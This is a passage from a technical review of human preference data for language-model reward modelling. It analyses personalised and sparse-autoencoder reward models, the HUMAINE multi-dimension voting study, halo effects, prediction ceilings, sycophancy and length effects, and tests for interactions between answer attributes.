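The fitted model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out votes from 200 Community Alignment annotators with a median of 225 pairs each, three percentage points more than the reward model it started from. Removing the annotator-specific part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 new annotators, learning personal weights from five pairs lowered accuracy by about a point, and learning them from 50 pairs did not improve on the shared weights.

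The method can find individual tastes when they are strong enough. Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But two opposed groups are an easy case, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed weaker preferences.

The two results on Community Alignment are less contradictory than they look. WIMHF estimated one extra number per person for a feature already known to divide people, while Eldagla and colleagues' model had to learn the directions on which people disagree and each person's position on them at the same time. The studies also used different samples and measures of success.

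PRISM fits this reading. Chen and colleagues found that some of its participants consistently reward length more than others. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But most people had only about six conversations, so weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only about 0.02 across the features tested. The most useful personal information, people's written comments on other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a more flexible model of the whole population raised it by 1.11 points.

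*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The experiment brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model fine-tuned on their own earlier ratings to a generic one, but only marginally to a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings.

### Sparse features inside a reward model

WIMHF explains votes after the fact. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They train an autoencoder on the activity halfway through a Llama 3 model, discard the later layers, and compute the reward as

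$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this gives about 65,000 features, and each answer activates 192 of them. Training on preference pairs sets the weights $w_i$, so people don't have to rate separate attributes, as they do for ArmoRM.

GPT-4o named the features afterwards. One for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. The names are again approximate. For example, a feature labelled "ethical considerations" also responds to the stock closing line that invites further questions.

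When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, rewards rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. This shows that the weight can control rewards, but they don't report whether the model then chose better answers.

On RewardBench 2, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Llama-based model and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features contribute. But preference training also adjusted the layers that feed the autoencoder. Those layers can combine several qualities of an answer before SARM sums its features, so the reward is additive in those features but may not be additive in qualities such as correctness and length.

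Internal activity may also carry information about correctness that text embeddings lack. *SparseRM* (2025) selected the ten most prominent features inside Gemma 2 9B for TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and linked four of them to judging whether statements are correct. One is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks", but that label could equally describe a feature that responds to people talking about errors. Giving the model true and false answers with similar wording and tone would test this directly.

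## When the same person rates the parts and the whole

A feature found inside a reward model is something software can detect in an answer, but the voter may not have noticed it. HUMAINE, a study first published in 2025, asks each participant to talk to two AI models, say which was better on four separate dimensions, and then pick an overall winner. Participants choose their own topics and apply their own standards, while HelpSteer's annotators, who also rated both the parts and the whole, followed detailed guidelines on what to value.

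Prolific, which runs HUMAINE, sells access to study participants. Its sales page, *Validate your AI models with real-world testing*, advertises more than 200,000 of them to AI developers. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in one of the study's main results, that software can't reliably predict which answer a person will prefer.

### The design and the four dimensions

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, report comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Every message a participant typed went to both models at once, which kept the two conversations comparable. After at least three turns, the participant chose model A, model B or a tie on each of four dimensions:

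- core task performance and reasoning, meaning how well the model did what the user wanted
- communication style and presentation, including tone, personality and level of detail
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness, meaning how smoothly the model handled the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety, including reliability and transparency

The question about the overall winner came last, according to *HUMAINE* (2025), Prolific's earlier account of the method.

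The four dimensions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, and rated the models in 30 ways. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that would explain why many ratings rise and fall together. They had expected five factors, but when they fitted a five-factor model, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the researchers had no grounds in these ratings for treating the two as separate.

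Petrova and colleagues settled on four dimensions as a compromise between the data and the concepts they wanted to measure. They report that the ratings grouped under each dimension agree closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this agreement, was 0.89 or higher), but that doesn't show that the dimensions differ from each other. If one general impression influenced all 30 ratings, the ratings within every group would still agree.

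### What 65% ties do to a weight for safety

Participants rated the two models as tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but as tied overall in only 10%. The tie rate was 17–20% for communication style, depending on the participants' age, and 32–39% for core task performance. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that an open-ended chat makes safety hard to judge. *HUMAINE* also suggests that safety may not have applied to many of the conversations. For example, someone who asks two models about football may have no reason to trust one more than the other.

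A researcher could code each dimension as +1 if A won it, −1 if B did and 0 for a tie, then fit an additive model to the overall winners. Safety is tied in 65% of comparisons, so those comparisons provide almost no information about its weight. The remaining 35% is still about 8,400 comparisons, so the loss of precision is not serious.

The ties matter more if the researcher compares standardized weights, which multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its score. When A and B win equally often, that standard deviation is the square root of the share of comparisons without a tie. It is 0.59 for safety and about 0.91 for style. If a win on safety moved the verdict as much as a win on style, safety's standardized weight would still be about a third smaller. A reader could easily mistake this for indifference to safety, but the weight would be smaller only because people seldom saw a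 difference in safety.

The unstandardized weight avoids that problem, but it describes only the conversations where someone saw a difference, which may be unusual. It could also be too large. A participant who strongly prefers A may also choose A for trust, while one who slightly prefers A may call trust a tie. A win on trust would then indicate a strong preference, and the regression would give it a large weight even if trust had no influence on the verdict.

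To rank the models, Petrova and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model with room for ties:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

Here $\eta$ is A's advantage over B, and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Two equal models tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so $\nu$ is about 3.7 if they tie 65% of the time and about 0.22 if they tie 10% of the time. Each dimension has its own $\nu$ and its own model scores, so the ranking doesn't measure how much each dimension counts toward the overall winner. Outsiders could estimate those weights from the votes, which are public.

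### One factor and three kinds of verdict

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a larger run, through June 2026, with 51 models and 50,769 votes that named an overall winner. In a factor analysis of the five ratings, a single factor explains 65% of their variance. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, that correlation would be about 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the type of factor analysis.

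Ties limit how high this figure can go. With the paper's tie rates, safety and the overall winner could correlate at no more than about 0.62 on this coding, even if every participant who saw a difference in safety also chose the model they rated safer as the overall winner. The ratings may therefore conflict less often than the 65% suggests.

Prolific also sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how the four dimensions lined up with the overall winner. The last column gives participants' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how likely they were to use the winner again.

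| Verdict | Pattern | Share | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | All dimensions favour the winner, with at most one tie | 42% | 4.52 |
| Focus | Some dimensions favour the winner and the rest tie | 41% | 4.40 |
| Flip | At least one dimension favours the loser | 17% | 4.27 |

In a sweep or a focus verdict, no dimension favors the loser, so any set of positive weights predicts the winner. These two kinds of verdict make up 83% of the votes, so an additive model fitted to the participants' own ratings would look accurate even if its weights were badly wrong.

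Only flips can show which dimensions matter more. If someone picks A overall and on task performance, but prefers B on style and fluidity and calls safety a tie, then task performance must outweigh style and fluidity combined. Prolific describes flips as conscious trade-offs. Some may be slips, but the lower satisfaction suggests that many of these participants had mixed feelings about the winner.

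### A halo effect or real agreement

Prolific attributes the single factor to a halo effect, but a real correlation between the dimensions could produce the same result. A more capable model may give better information, explain it more clearly and follow the conversation more closely, so an unbiased judge would often prefer it on every dimension.

Factor analysis can't tell the two apart. It treats each rating as

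$$r_k = \lambda_k\, g + e_k$$

where $g$ is the shared factor, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly rating $k$ depends on it, and $e_k$ is everything else. If the ratings have equal variance of 1 and the $e_k$ are unrelated, the correlation between ratings $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. This holds whether $g$ is an impression in the participant's head or a real difference in quality between the models.

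The order of the questions doesn't settle it either. When the overall question comes last, participants haven't yet committed to a winner as they rate the dimensions, but after several turns of conversation they probably have a favourite. This order also adds a second reason for the overall choice to match the ratings, since someone who has just chosen A four times will naturally choose A again.

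The patterns seem to depend partly on the rater. Participants who produced one pattern of ratings were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to produce it again with different models and topics, which wouldn't happen if the patterns depended only on the answers. (This must be an average over finer patterns than the three families, because 2.7 times 42% is more than 100%.) Some participants may choose the same model on every question, while others may call a tie whenever they are unsure. Age, country, education and ethnicity explain only about 1% of the differences in how people judge.

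But a halo effect can't fully explain the ratings, because on its own it would give each model roughly the same rank on every dimension. In the ICLR paper, Grok-3 ranked second on core task performance and eighth on style, while Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity and twelfth on safety.

PRISM, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, gives better evidence that people perceive separate attributes. Participants first said how much seven attributes mattered to them, then rated answers, and later scored their favourite answer on the same attributes. When averaged by model, the attribute scores correlated at 0.92 with each other, which looks like a single general quality. But people who said they cared about an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had scored highly on it. This effect remained after Chen and colleagues removed the general quality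 from the scores, and vanished when they paired each stated priority with scores on a different attribute. A halo effect in one person's scores can't explain this, because the attribute scores came from other participants.

HUMAINE could distinguish between the explanations by asking new people to read the finished conversations and each judge only one dimension. Hosking and colleagues' distractors suggest that even separate raters can share a first impression, but these readers would not be trying to stay consistent with an overall verdict.

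### The ceiling at 66%

Prolific also tried to predict the overall winner from the conversations alone. It measured length, structure, hedging and sycophancy, had a language model score the quality of the answers, and trained models on these features. Some models predicted the winner directly, while a two-stage model first predicted the participant's verdict on each of the four dimensions and then combined those predictions. Both approaches were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

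The two-stage result is informative because the participants' actual ratings almost never leave the winner in doubt. If software could reproduce those ratings, even a crude sum would get most decisive votes right. The main difficulty must therefore lie in predicting how a person will rate the dimensions, and a better formula for combining them would not help much. (The human ratings do have an unfair advantage if the overall impression shaped them.)

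Several attempts to beat 66% failed:

- A language model that read both conversations and picked the winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when it also saw the participant's past reasoning.
- A model that sorted voters into hidden groups with different tastes gave no improvement.
- A language model studied known choices and proposed features that might explain them, such as committing to a recommendation. When Prolific scored these features without revealing the winner, adding them lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

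Sentence embeddings, which mostly capture the subject of a text, reached only 59%. The model scored the same 66% on people whose votes were not in the training data, so it was not just memorising individuals' habits.

The ceiling also depends on how the study pairs models. An algorithm favours pairs of similar strength, because comparing them gives the most information about the ranking. These comparisons are also the hardest to predict, so the same software would probably score higher on randomly chosen pairs. Prolific found that the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large when the winner was clear as when the comparison was close.

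Chen and colleagues reached a similar 65.8% on PRISM with a linear model that used simple text features, the model that wrote each answer, and the answer's position on the screen. But PRISM's answers were much shorter and came from older models, so the similarity is weak evidence for a general limit. Outsiders can't check HUMAINE's ceiling directly because Prolific does not release the conversations.

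### How consistent would the same person be?

The remaining 34% may reflect something the software can't measure, or it may be noise from people choosing differently from one day to the next. Prolific plans to have the same people repeat the same comparisons to find out.

In a small test of this kind, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. Each comparison was between an answer that drew on the person's own history and one that did not. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

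This doesn't mean that no software could predict more than 68% of their choices. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of choosing the answer they lean towards, independently each time. The two choices then match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

but software that always picked the favoured answer would be right 80% of the time. At the other extreme, the person might be completely certain about 36% of pairs and toss a coin for the rest. Their choices would still match 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), and now the best possible prediction would also be right 68% of the time. Any mixture of firm and uncertain preferences that gives 68% agreement puts the limit between these two figures.

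HUMAINE's 66% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it. The 68.0% also comes from only 75 comparisons, so its standard error is at least five points. HUMAINE's participants may also be more consistent or less so.

Inconsistency probably matters most when the options are close. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people faced the same moral choices about patients in several sessions. Their answers were less stable when a choice involved more trade-offs, and when they found it harder.

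### Are the 65% and the 66% connected?

Prolific argues that the factor's 65% share of the variance acts as a natural ceiling on accuracy, because if most of what participants record is a single judgment, software can at best recover that judgment. It adds that the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

The argument doesn't work, because the two percentages measure different things. A share of variance starts at zero when the predictor is useless, while accuracy on a two-way choice starts at 50%. If a predictor's score and a person's underlying preference both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$ between them, the predictor picks the right side with probability

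$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Suppose software recovered the single factor perfectly, and the factor explained 65% of the variance in the overall preference. The software's output would then have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.65}$, or about 0.81, with the overall preference, and the software would be right about 80% of the time. An accuracy of 66% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.48, so the predictor explains about 23% of the variance.

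The factor also describes how the five ratings relate to one another, not how they relate to the conversation. If every participant tossed a coin to pick a model and chose it in all five answers, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict more than half the votes. The figures 65 and 66 are most likely close by coincidence.

### Comparing answers across models and within them

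Prolific also used 49,383 votes to estimate how an answer's features affect its chance of winning. A language model scored each conversation on features such as substance, which is how far the answer achieved the user's goal. The table gives the odds ratio for winning when one side's lead on a feature rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
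| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The pooled figures ignore which models wrote the answers. The within-model figures come from a regression that also estimates each model's overall strength, as Arena's style control does. They show whether a model does better than usual against a given opponent when its answer is, for example, more sycophantic than usual. According to these figures, an answer with more substance has a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, a more sycophantic answer 53%, and a more verbose answer 49%.

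The two columns differ because a model's overall strength can confound the pooled odds ratios. Suppose flattery has no effect on voters, but the stronger model in each pair usually flatters more. The more flattering answer will then win most contests, and the pooled odds ratio will be above 1. Adding a strength term for each model to the regression brings the odds ratio down to 1. Some of the pooled effect of substance presumably arises because strong models achieve the user's goal more often and are also better in other ways.

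In log odds, the within-model sycophancy effect is about 60% smaller than the pooled one. Prolific explains this by saying that weak models happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so that would make the pooled odds ratio lower than the within-model one. For the pooled odds ratio to be higher, the more sycophantic models must tend to be stronger in other respects. Either Prolific's description of these models is wrong, or the two regressions differ in a way Prolific does not mention.

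The within-model figure better reflects what voters reward in an answer, and it still shows a small preference for flattery. The effect did not change when Prolific controlled for substance. Voters also slightly disfavoured answers whose confidence better matched the evidence (odds ratio 0.91), which fits the earlier findings on assertiveness.

Substance has the largest effect of the three, but like some of the attributes in Sharma and colleagues' study, it is close to an overall judgment. A broad score like this can easily have a larger effect than a narrow one such as sycophancy, even if people care a great deal about the narrow quality.

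Prolific's verbosity result and Arena's positive weight on length probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. Prolific reports that only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. With odds this close to even, most pairs must have had equal verbosity, which would be rare for word counts but common for a coarse score from a language model. Such a score may also reflect padding more than length. The range of lengths could matter too. In PRISM, where half the answers had 57 words or fewer, Chen and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100.

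Prolific concludes that substance beats surface by about 2.5 to 1, meaning that more effective answers won without help from length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as less effective answers won while being longer or more flattering. The gap between the two kinds of win narrowed from about 10 percentage points of all contests in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share decided on surface qualities rose from 6.6% toward 9%. If that share is the second kind of win, the two kinds together make up only about a quarter of the votes, and the ratio has fallen to roughly 1.7 to 1. Prolific thinks the models have become more alike in substance, so flattery or length decides more contests.

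## What the cases show about interactions between attributes

Most of the models described so far are weighted sums, which leave out interactions. How much that matters depends on how common interactions are. This is hard to judge, because several different effects can look like interactions:

- One attribute can change the value of another. Readers might like extra length in a correct answer and dislike it in a wrong one.
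- The prompt or the setting can change an attribute's weight, or even its sign. A refusal may be welcome when the request is harmful and annoying when it is harmless.
- One attribute can change how people rate another. For example, crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors in assertive answers.
- The effect can depend on the scale. It may show up in win rates, for example, and vanish in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning).

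People who judge purely by adding can still produce the effects on ratings and on scale, so neither shows that preferences themselves interact.

### Effects that come and go with the scale

Suppose two answers are evenly matched, and each of two attributes would add 1 to the log-odds that answer A wins.

| Attributes in A's favour | Log-odds | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
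| One | 1 | 73% |
| Both | 2 | 88% |

One attribute alone raises the win rate by 23 percentage points, but adding the other raises it by only 15 more. An analyst looking at win rates would conclude that each attribute matters less when the other is present, but there is no interaction in log-odds. Conversely, if having both attributes raised the win rate to 96%, their effects would look additive in win rates, but the log-odds would jump from 1 with one attribute to about 3.2 with both.

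Ratings have the same problem. In the earlier example, formatting added two points to the rating of a correct answer and one point to that of a wrong answer. If the correct answer went from 6 to 8 and the wrong one from 3 to 4, both ratings rose by a third, so taking logarithms of the ratings would remove the interaction.

Log-odds are the natural scale for votes, because the Bradley–Terry model adds on that scale. But pooling votes from people with different tastes can make attributes appear to interact when they don't. Suppose half the voters ignore both attributes and choose at random, while for the other half each attribute adds 3 to the log-odds. Across all voters, a response with one attribute beats a response with neither 73% of the time, and a response with both does so 75% of the time. The first attribute therefore adds about 1.0 to the pooled log-odds, and the second adds only 0.1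 more. A regression on pooled votes, such as Arena's, could find an interaction that no individual voter has.

### Why a reversal is better evidence

Rescaling can change the size of the gaps between scores but not their order, so it can't turn a loss into a gain. A change in an effect's sign is therefore stronger evidence against additivity than a change in its size.

An apparent reversal can still have other causes. Suppose readers like answers of 200 words best, whatever the question. A regression will then give length a positive weight among answers of 50 to 150 words and a negative weight among answers of 300 to 500 words, but a sum with a curved term for length fits both sets. PRISM's answers were mostly short, so the large positive weight on length there is weak evidence of how people react to answers of several hundred words.

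An unmeasured attribute can also reverse a sign, for instance if longer answers contain more information in one dataset and more padding in another.

An experiment can avoid both problems by showing people correct and wrong answers at the same two lengths, with the same kind of text added to make the longer versions.

### When one attribute changes another's rating

Suppose readers take one point off an answer's score for every factual error they notice, and they notice 60% of the errors in cautious answers but only 10% in assertive ones. If experts count the errors, each error lowers the score by an average of 0.6 points in a cautious answer and 0.1 in an assertive one, so a regression on the experts' counts will show an interaction between errors and tone. If the readers mark the errors themselves, each marked error lowers the score by one point whatever the tone, and the interaction disappears.

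The regression that uses the readers' marks is better for finding out what people value. The one that uses the experts' counts matters more to a developer who trains a model on the ratings, because the model could learn that errors barely lower its rating as long as it sounds sure.

Perceptions of other attributes may shift in the same way. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that people rated their chosen answer as slightly more helpful and creative when it had more lists and headings than the other answers. The layout may have raised the ratings, or the formatted answers may really have been more helpful.

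Annotation guidelines can be written to keep attributes separate. For example, under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published with HelpSteer3-Preference, an answer can count as succinct even if it is wrong.

### Weights that change with the prompt

The evidence that attribute weights depend on the prompt is better. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the leading attributes differ between scenarios, and ArmoRM's gate sets its weights from the prompt for this reason. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters penalise refusals while HH-RLHF's annotators favour answers that deflect harmful requests. But the two datasets also differ in who judged the answers and what instructions they had, so the prompts may not explain the difference.

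PRISM allows a fairer comparison because the same people had unguided conversations as well as ones about their values and about controversial topics. The table shows Chen and colleagues' average weights, in rating points per standard deviation of each feature, and how the weights changed with the type of conversation.

| Feature | Average weight | Change in controversial conversations | Change per standard deviation of prompt length |
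|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | +1.68 | +1.38 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | −1.43 | −0.25 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | +1.18 | −0.06 |

The changes for controversial topics are relative to unguided conversations. Those for length, relevance and refusals are statistically significant, and so is the effect of prompt length on the weight given to length. The other changes in the table could be due to chance.

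None of these changes is big enough to reverse the sign of an average weight. When the topic was controversial, length gained weight and relevance lost it, so people weren't just using more of the rating scale, which would have increased every weight in the same proportion.

Some reversals may not show up in the averages. Chen and colleagues found that the weight on length averaged 0.23 and varied as much between one person's conversations as between people, with a standard deviation of 0.17 in each case. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed and independent, length has a negative weight in about one conversation in six. This estimate is rough because each conversation has at most four rated answers, and a curved effect of length could look like a varying weight.

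Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, studied the same dataset with different attributes. They used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a text has a quality such as compassion, curiosity or toxicity. Its scores for reasoning and nuance were correlated at about 0.9, so they multiplied them into a single score. They then fitted a separate regression to each type of conversation.

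Reasoning and nuance mattered more when the topic was controversial. A rise of ten percentage points in the combined score for reasoning and nuance raised the odds of being the top-rated answer by about 8% in unguided conversations, 14% in conversations about values and 16% in controversial ones. The paper's figures are 12%, 27% and 33%, but they overstate the effect of a small rise because they were calculated by dividing the effect of a rise from 0 to 100% by ten. The gap between unguided and controversial conversations is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

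The results for toxicity are less clear. Toxic answers were significantly more likely to get the top rating only in controversial conversations, where the estimate was 0.91 in log-odds (standard error 0.39). The estimates for the other two types of conversation were 0.23 (standard error 0.59) and 0.73 (standard error 0.68). These estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differs between types.

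Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested a product term. Toxicity lowered an answer's rating, but less so when the user's own prompt was toxic. The published coefficients imply that a fully toxic answer loses about 48% of its rating after a civil prompt and 34% after a fully toxic one. Because the prompt changes only the size of the effect, and the regression predicts the logarithm of the rating, the interaction may depend on the scale. If users would rate a non-toxic answer 50 after a civil prompt and 71 after a fully toxic one, a fully toxic answer would lose about 24 points in both cases, and there would be no interaction in rating points.

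Toxicity lowered an answer's ratings but raised its odds of coming top, possibly because toxic answers divide people. Suppose three ordinary answers always get 60, and a toxic one gets 100 half the time and 1 the other half. The toxic answer comes top in half the conversations, twice as often as it would by chance, but its average rating is only 50.5. Whether an attribute's effect is positive or negative can therefore depend on whether researchers analyse ratings or choices.

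Weights also vary with the rater. People who wanted AI to reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and more to curiosity. Such differences can be statistically significant but small. *PluriHarms* (2026), which studies how harmful people find different prompts, lists 16 significant interactions between raters' traits and features of the prompt, but none has a coefficient above 0.04.

### Citations and the subject of the question

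*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied votes on AI answers to scientific questions. Its larger dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons judged by researchers. A rise of one standard deviation in the diversity of an answer's cited sources raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, but a rise of one standard deviation in its total number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points.

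Their regression let the weights vary between fields and between pairs of models, and the researchers then removed any variation that didn't improve the fit enough. In the regression on human votes, the weight on length still varied by both field and model pair after this step. This is modest evidence that the value of length depends on the field, though it doesn't show by how much.

One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points in ResearchQA, the smaller dataset, and lowered it by 1.2 points in SciArena, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The ResearchQA figure may partly reflect other differences between the two models tested, because all 169 comparisons are between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the regression has no term for which model wrote the answer. The two datasets' annotators also followed different procedures.

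### Why interactions can look important without improving predictions

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Each person made 15 choices. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they took to write, the importance of the recipient, and whether they were routine or novel. These attributes describe tasks, not AI responses, so the study's methods are more useful here than its findings about preferences.

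The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict the choices from the four attributes, with and without their six pairwise products. Adding the products did not improve average accuracy, which was 59.5% with them and 59.7% without them. Always guessing the more common choice would give 55.2%. The products accounted for 61.7% of the total feature importance in one of the models, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Without a gain in accuracy, that share is not strong evidence of interactions.

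Feature importance measures how much the trees used each feature, not how much accuracy they would lose without it. The shares add up to 100% no matter how badly the forest predicts. Six of the ten features were products, so their shares would have totaled 60% if every feature had been equally important.

Lai and colleagues explain that the products mostly repeat information already in the separate attributes. If each attribute is coded 0 or 1, the product of effort and sender importance is 1 only when both are 1. Across the 16 types of email, this product correlates at 0.58 with each of the two attributes. A tree can split on the product instead of on effort, and an effect that is largely due to effort is then attributed to the product.

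Another reason removing the products made so little difference is that a forest can learn interactions from the four attributes alone. For example, a tree can split on effort and then, among the high-effort emails, on the sender. Two of the other models, the gradient-boosted trees and the neural network, can too. Only the logistic regression cannot represent interactions without the products. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 58.7%, which is about five more correct predictions out of 750 and could easily be chance.

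Lai and colleagues still suspect that attributes interact. They point out that their analysis of variance, which found no significant interactions, had little power because it used only the 16 average scores. That is a fair point, but the forest's importance figures don't make up for the low power.

The same caution applies to Li (2025), who fitted decision trees to HelpSteer2's five ratings to predict the preferences of language models. A tree can represent an interaction because each split can depend on the results of earlier ones, but it would also need many branches to approximate a plain sum.

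### Direct tests of one attribute against another

Few studies directly test whether one attribute of an answer changes how much another affects preference. Hou and colleagues tested this for length and citation diversity by including the product of the two attributes in ten regressions, one each for people and four LLM judges on each of two datasets. The product was significant only for the Llama judge on SciArena. This is weak evidence of an interaction, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time if no interactions existed.

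The lack of an effect in the human votes is not strong evidence against an interaction either. Even with 12,249 comparisons, the margin of error on the effect of citation diversity was 1.7 points, almost as large as the effect itself, which was 1.8 points. Interactions are harder to detect than the effects of single attributes. In a balanced experiment with two attributes at two levels each, the interaction is the difference between one attribute's effects at the two levels of the other. This difference has twice the standard error of the attribute's average effect. Researchers therefore need four times as much data to detect an interaction as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as much to detect one half as large.

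There seems to be no published experiment in which people gave overall verdicts on correct and incorrect answers, each in a short and a long version. The closest test, in *One Bias After Another* (2026), measured how often five reward models preferred correct maths solutions over incorrect ones. Four did so 75–85% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56–71% when it was verbose. The fifth, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, rising from 49.5% to 83.7%.

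This shows that length affects the models' choices, but not that its effect depends on correctness. A constant penalty for length would also make a model more likely to reject a verbose correct solution. To find an interaction, researchers would have to compare the effect of length on correct solutions with its effect on incorrect ones. RM-Bench, the test NVIDIA used for HelpSteer3, has the combinations of answers needed for this comparison, but it also tests reward models instead of people.

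In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 votes by clinicians on AI answers to medical questions, along with ratings for accuracy and harmlessness. Across models, the correlation between popularity and accuracy was 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. Clinicians may check long answers less carefully, or let the detail make up for mistakes. But these correlations rest on only about a dozen models, which didn't all face the same cases, so the gap could be due to chance or to differences in the questions.

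The same data would allow a better test of whether accuracy counts for less in long answers. In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who chose between the answers also rated both of them. Elhassan and colleagues fitted only additive regressions to these votes, but a regression could also include the product of accuracy and length. A halo effect could still distort the accuracy ratings.

An overall preference for the model rated worse on one dimension doesn't show whether attributes interact. When a HUMAINE participant prefers one model overall but rates the other as safer, fixed weights can explain the choice, because the preferred model's lead on other dimensions may outweigh safety.

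Direct tests of how safety and helpfulness interact are just as rare. Zheng and colleagues came close with an experiment that varied the purpose of a request but not its wording. In one example, the user asks for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to find material that could offend people. Participants read the purpose and then rated one of five kinds of response, ranging from flat refusal to full compliance, on several seven-point scales.

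Zheng and colleagues found little sign that the value of a refusal depends on the harm in the request. Participants preferred full compliance whether or not the purpose was malicious, and the purpose made almost no difference to their ratings. But the researchers had asked them to imagine that the purpose was their own, and someone who wants offensive jokes will naturally be annoyed by a refusal. The researchers also chose requests that sounded neutral, so the result may not hold for a plainly dangerous one.

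An annotator who judges responses to someone else's request, perhaps with instructions to value safety, has a different role from the user who made it. The opposite effects of refusals on Arena and in HH-RLHF may therefore depend on who is judging as well as on what the user asked. An experiment could separate these factors by showing the same requests and responses to people who imagine making the request and to people who judge the responses as outsiders.

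## How well weighted sums predict overall judgments

Few studies test directly for interactions between attributes, but several report how well a weighted sum of attribute scores predicts people's overall judgments. Even if the sum predicts almost as well as a model that can learn any pattern in the text, interactions may still matter, because the two models rarely use the same information and a sum can predict well even when people don't judge by adding up attributes.

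### The results side by side

| Study | Verdicts to predict | Who or what scored the attributes | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness ratings of 37,120 answers | The people who rated helpfulness | 73.0% of variance | Correctness alone: 72.7% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,000 held-out votes | GPT-4 | 71.3% accuracy | Reward model with 52 billion parameters: about 72% |
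| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5,240 Arena votes | Mostly GPT-4-Turbo | 78.1% accuracy | None |
| UltraFeedback | Human choices in four datasets | GPT-4 | 71.0% accuracy | Reward model trained on GPT-4's overall scores: 69.9% |
| ArmoRM | RewardBench labels | A reward model | 89.0% accuracy | The model it started from: 83.6% |
| WIMHF | Votes in five datasets | A sparse autoencoder | AUC of 0.672 | Trained reward model: 0.766 |
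| HUMAINE, from conversations | Overall winners | Programs and a language model | About 66% accuracy | Language model that read both conversations: within about a point |
| HUMAINE, from people's ratings | Decisive votes | The participants themselves | At least 83% accuracy | None |

The table has no rows for Hosking and colleagues' study or the public leaderboards because their main results are weights and corrected rankings. The ArmoRM and HUMAINE rows are not strictly results for an additive model, because ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt and HUMAINE's 66% comes from more than one kind of model.

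These results use three different measures, so ranking them from best to worst would be a mistake. If scores follow normal distributions, a model that explains 73% of the variance in ratings would pick the higher-rated of two random answers about 83% of the time. An AUC of 0.672 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 62%.

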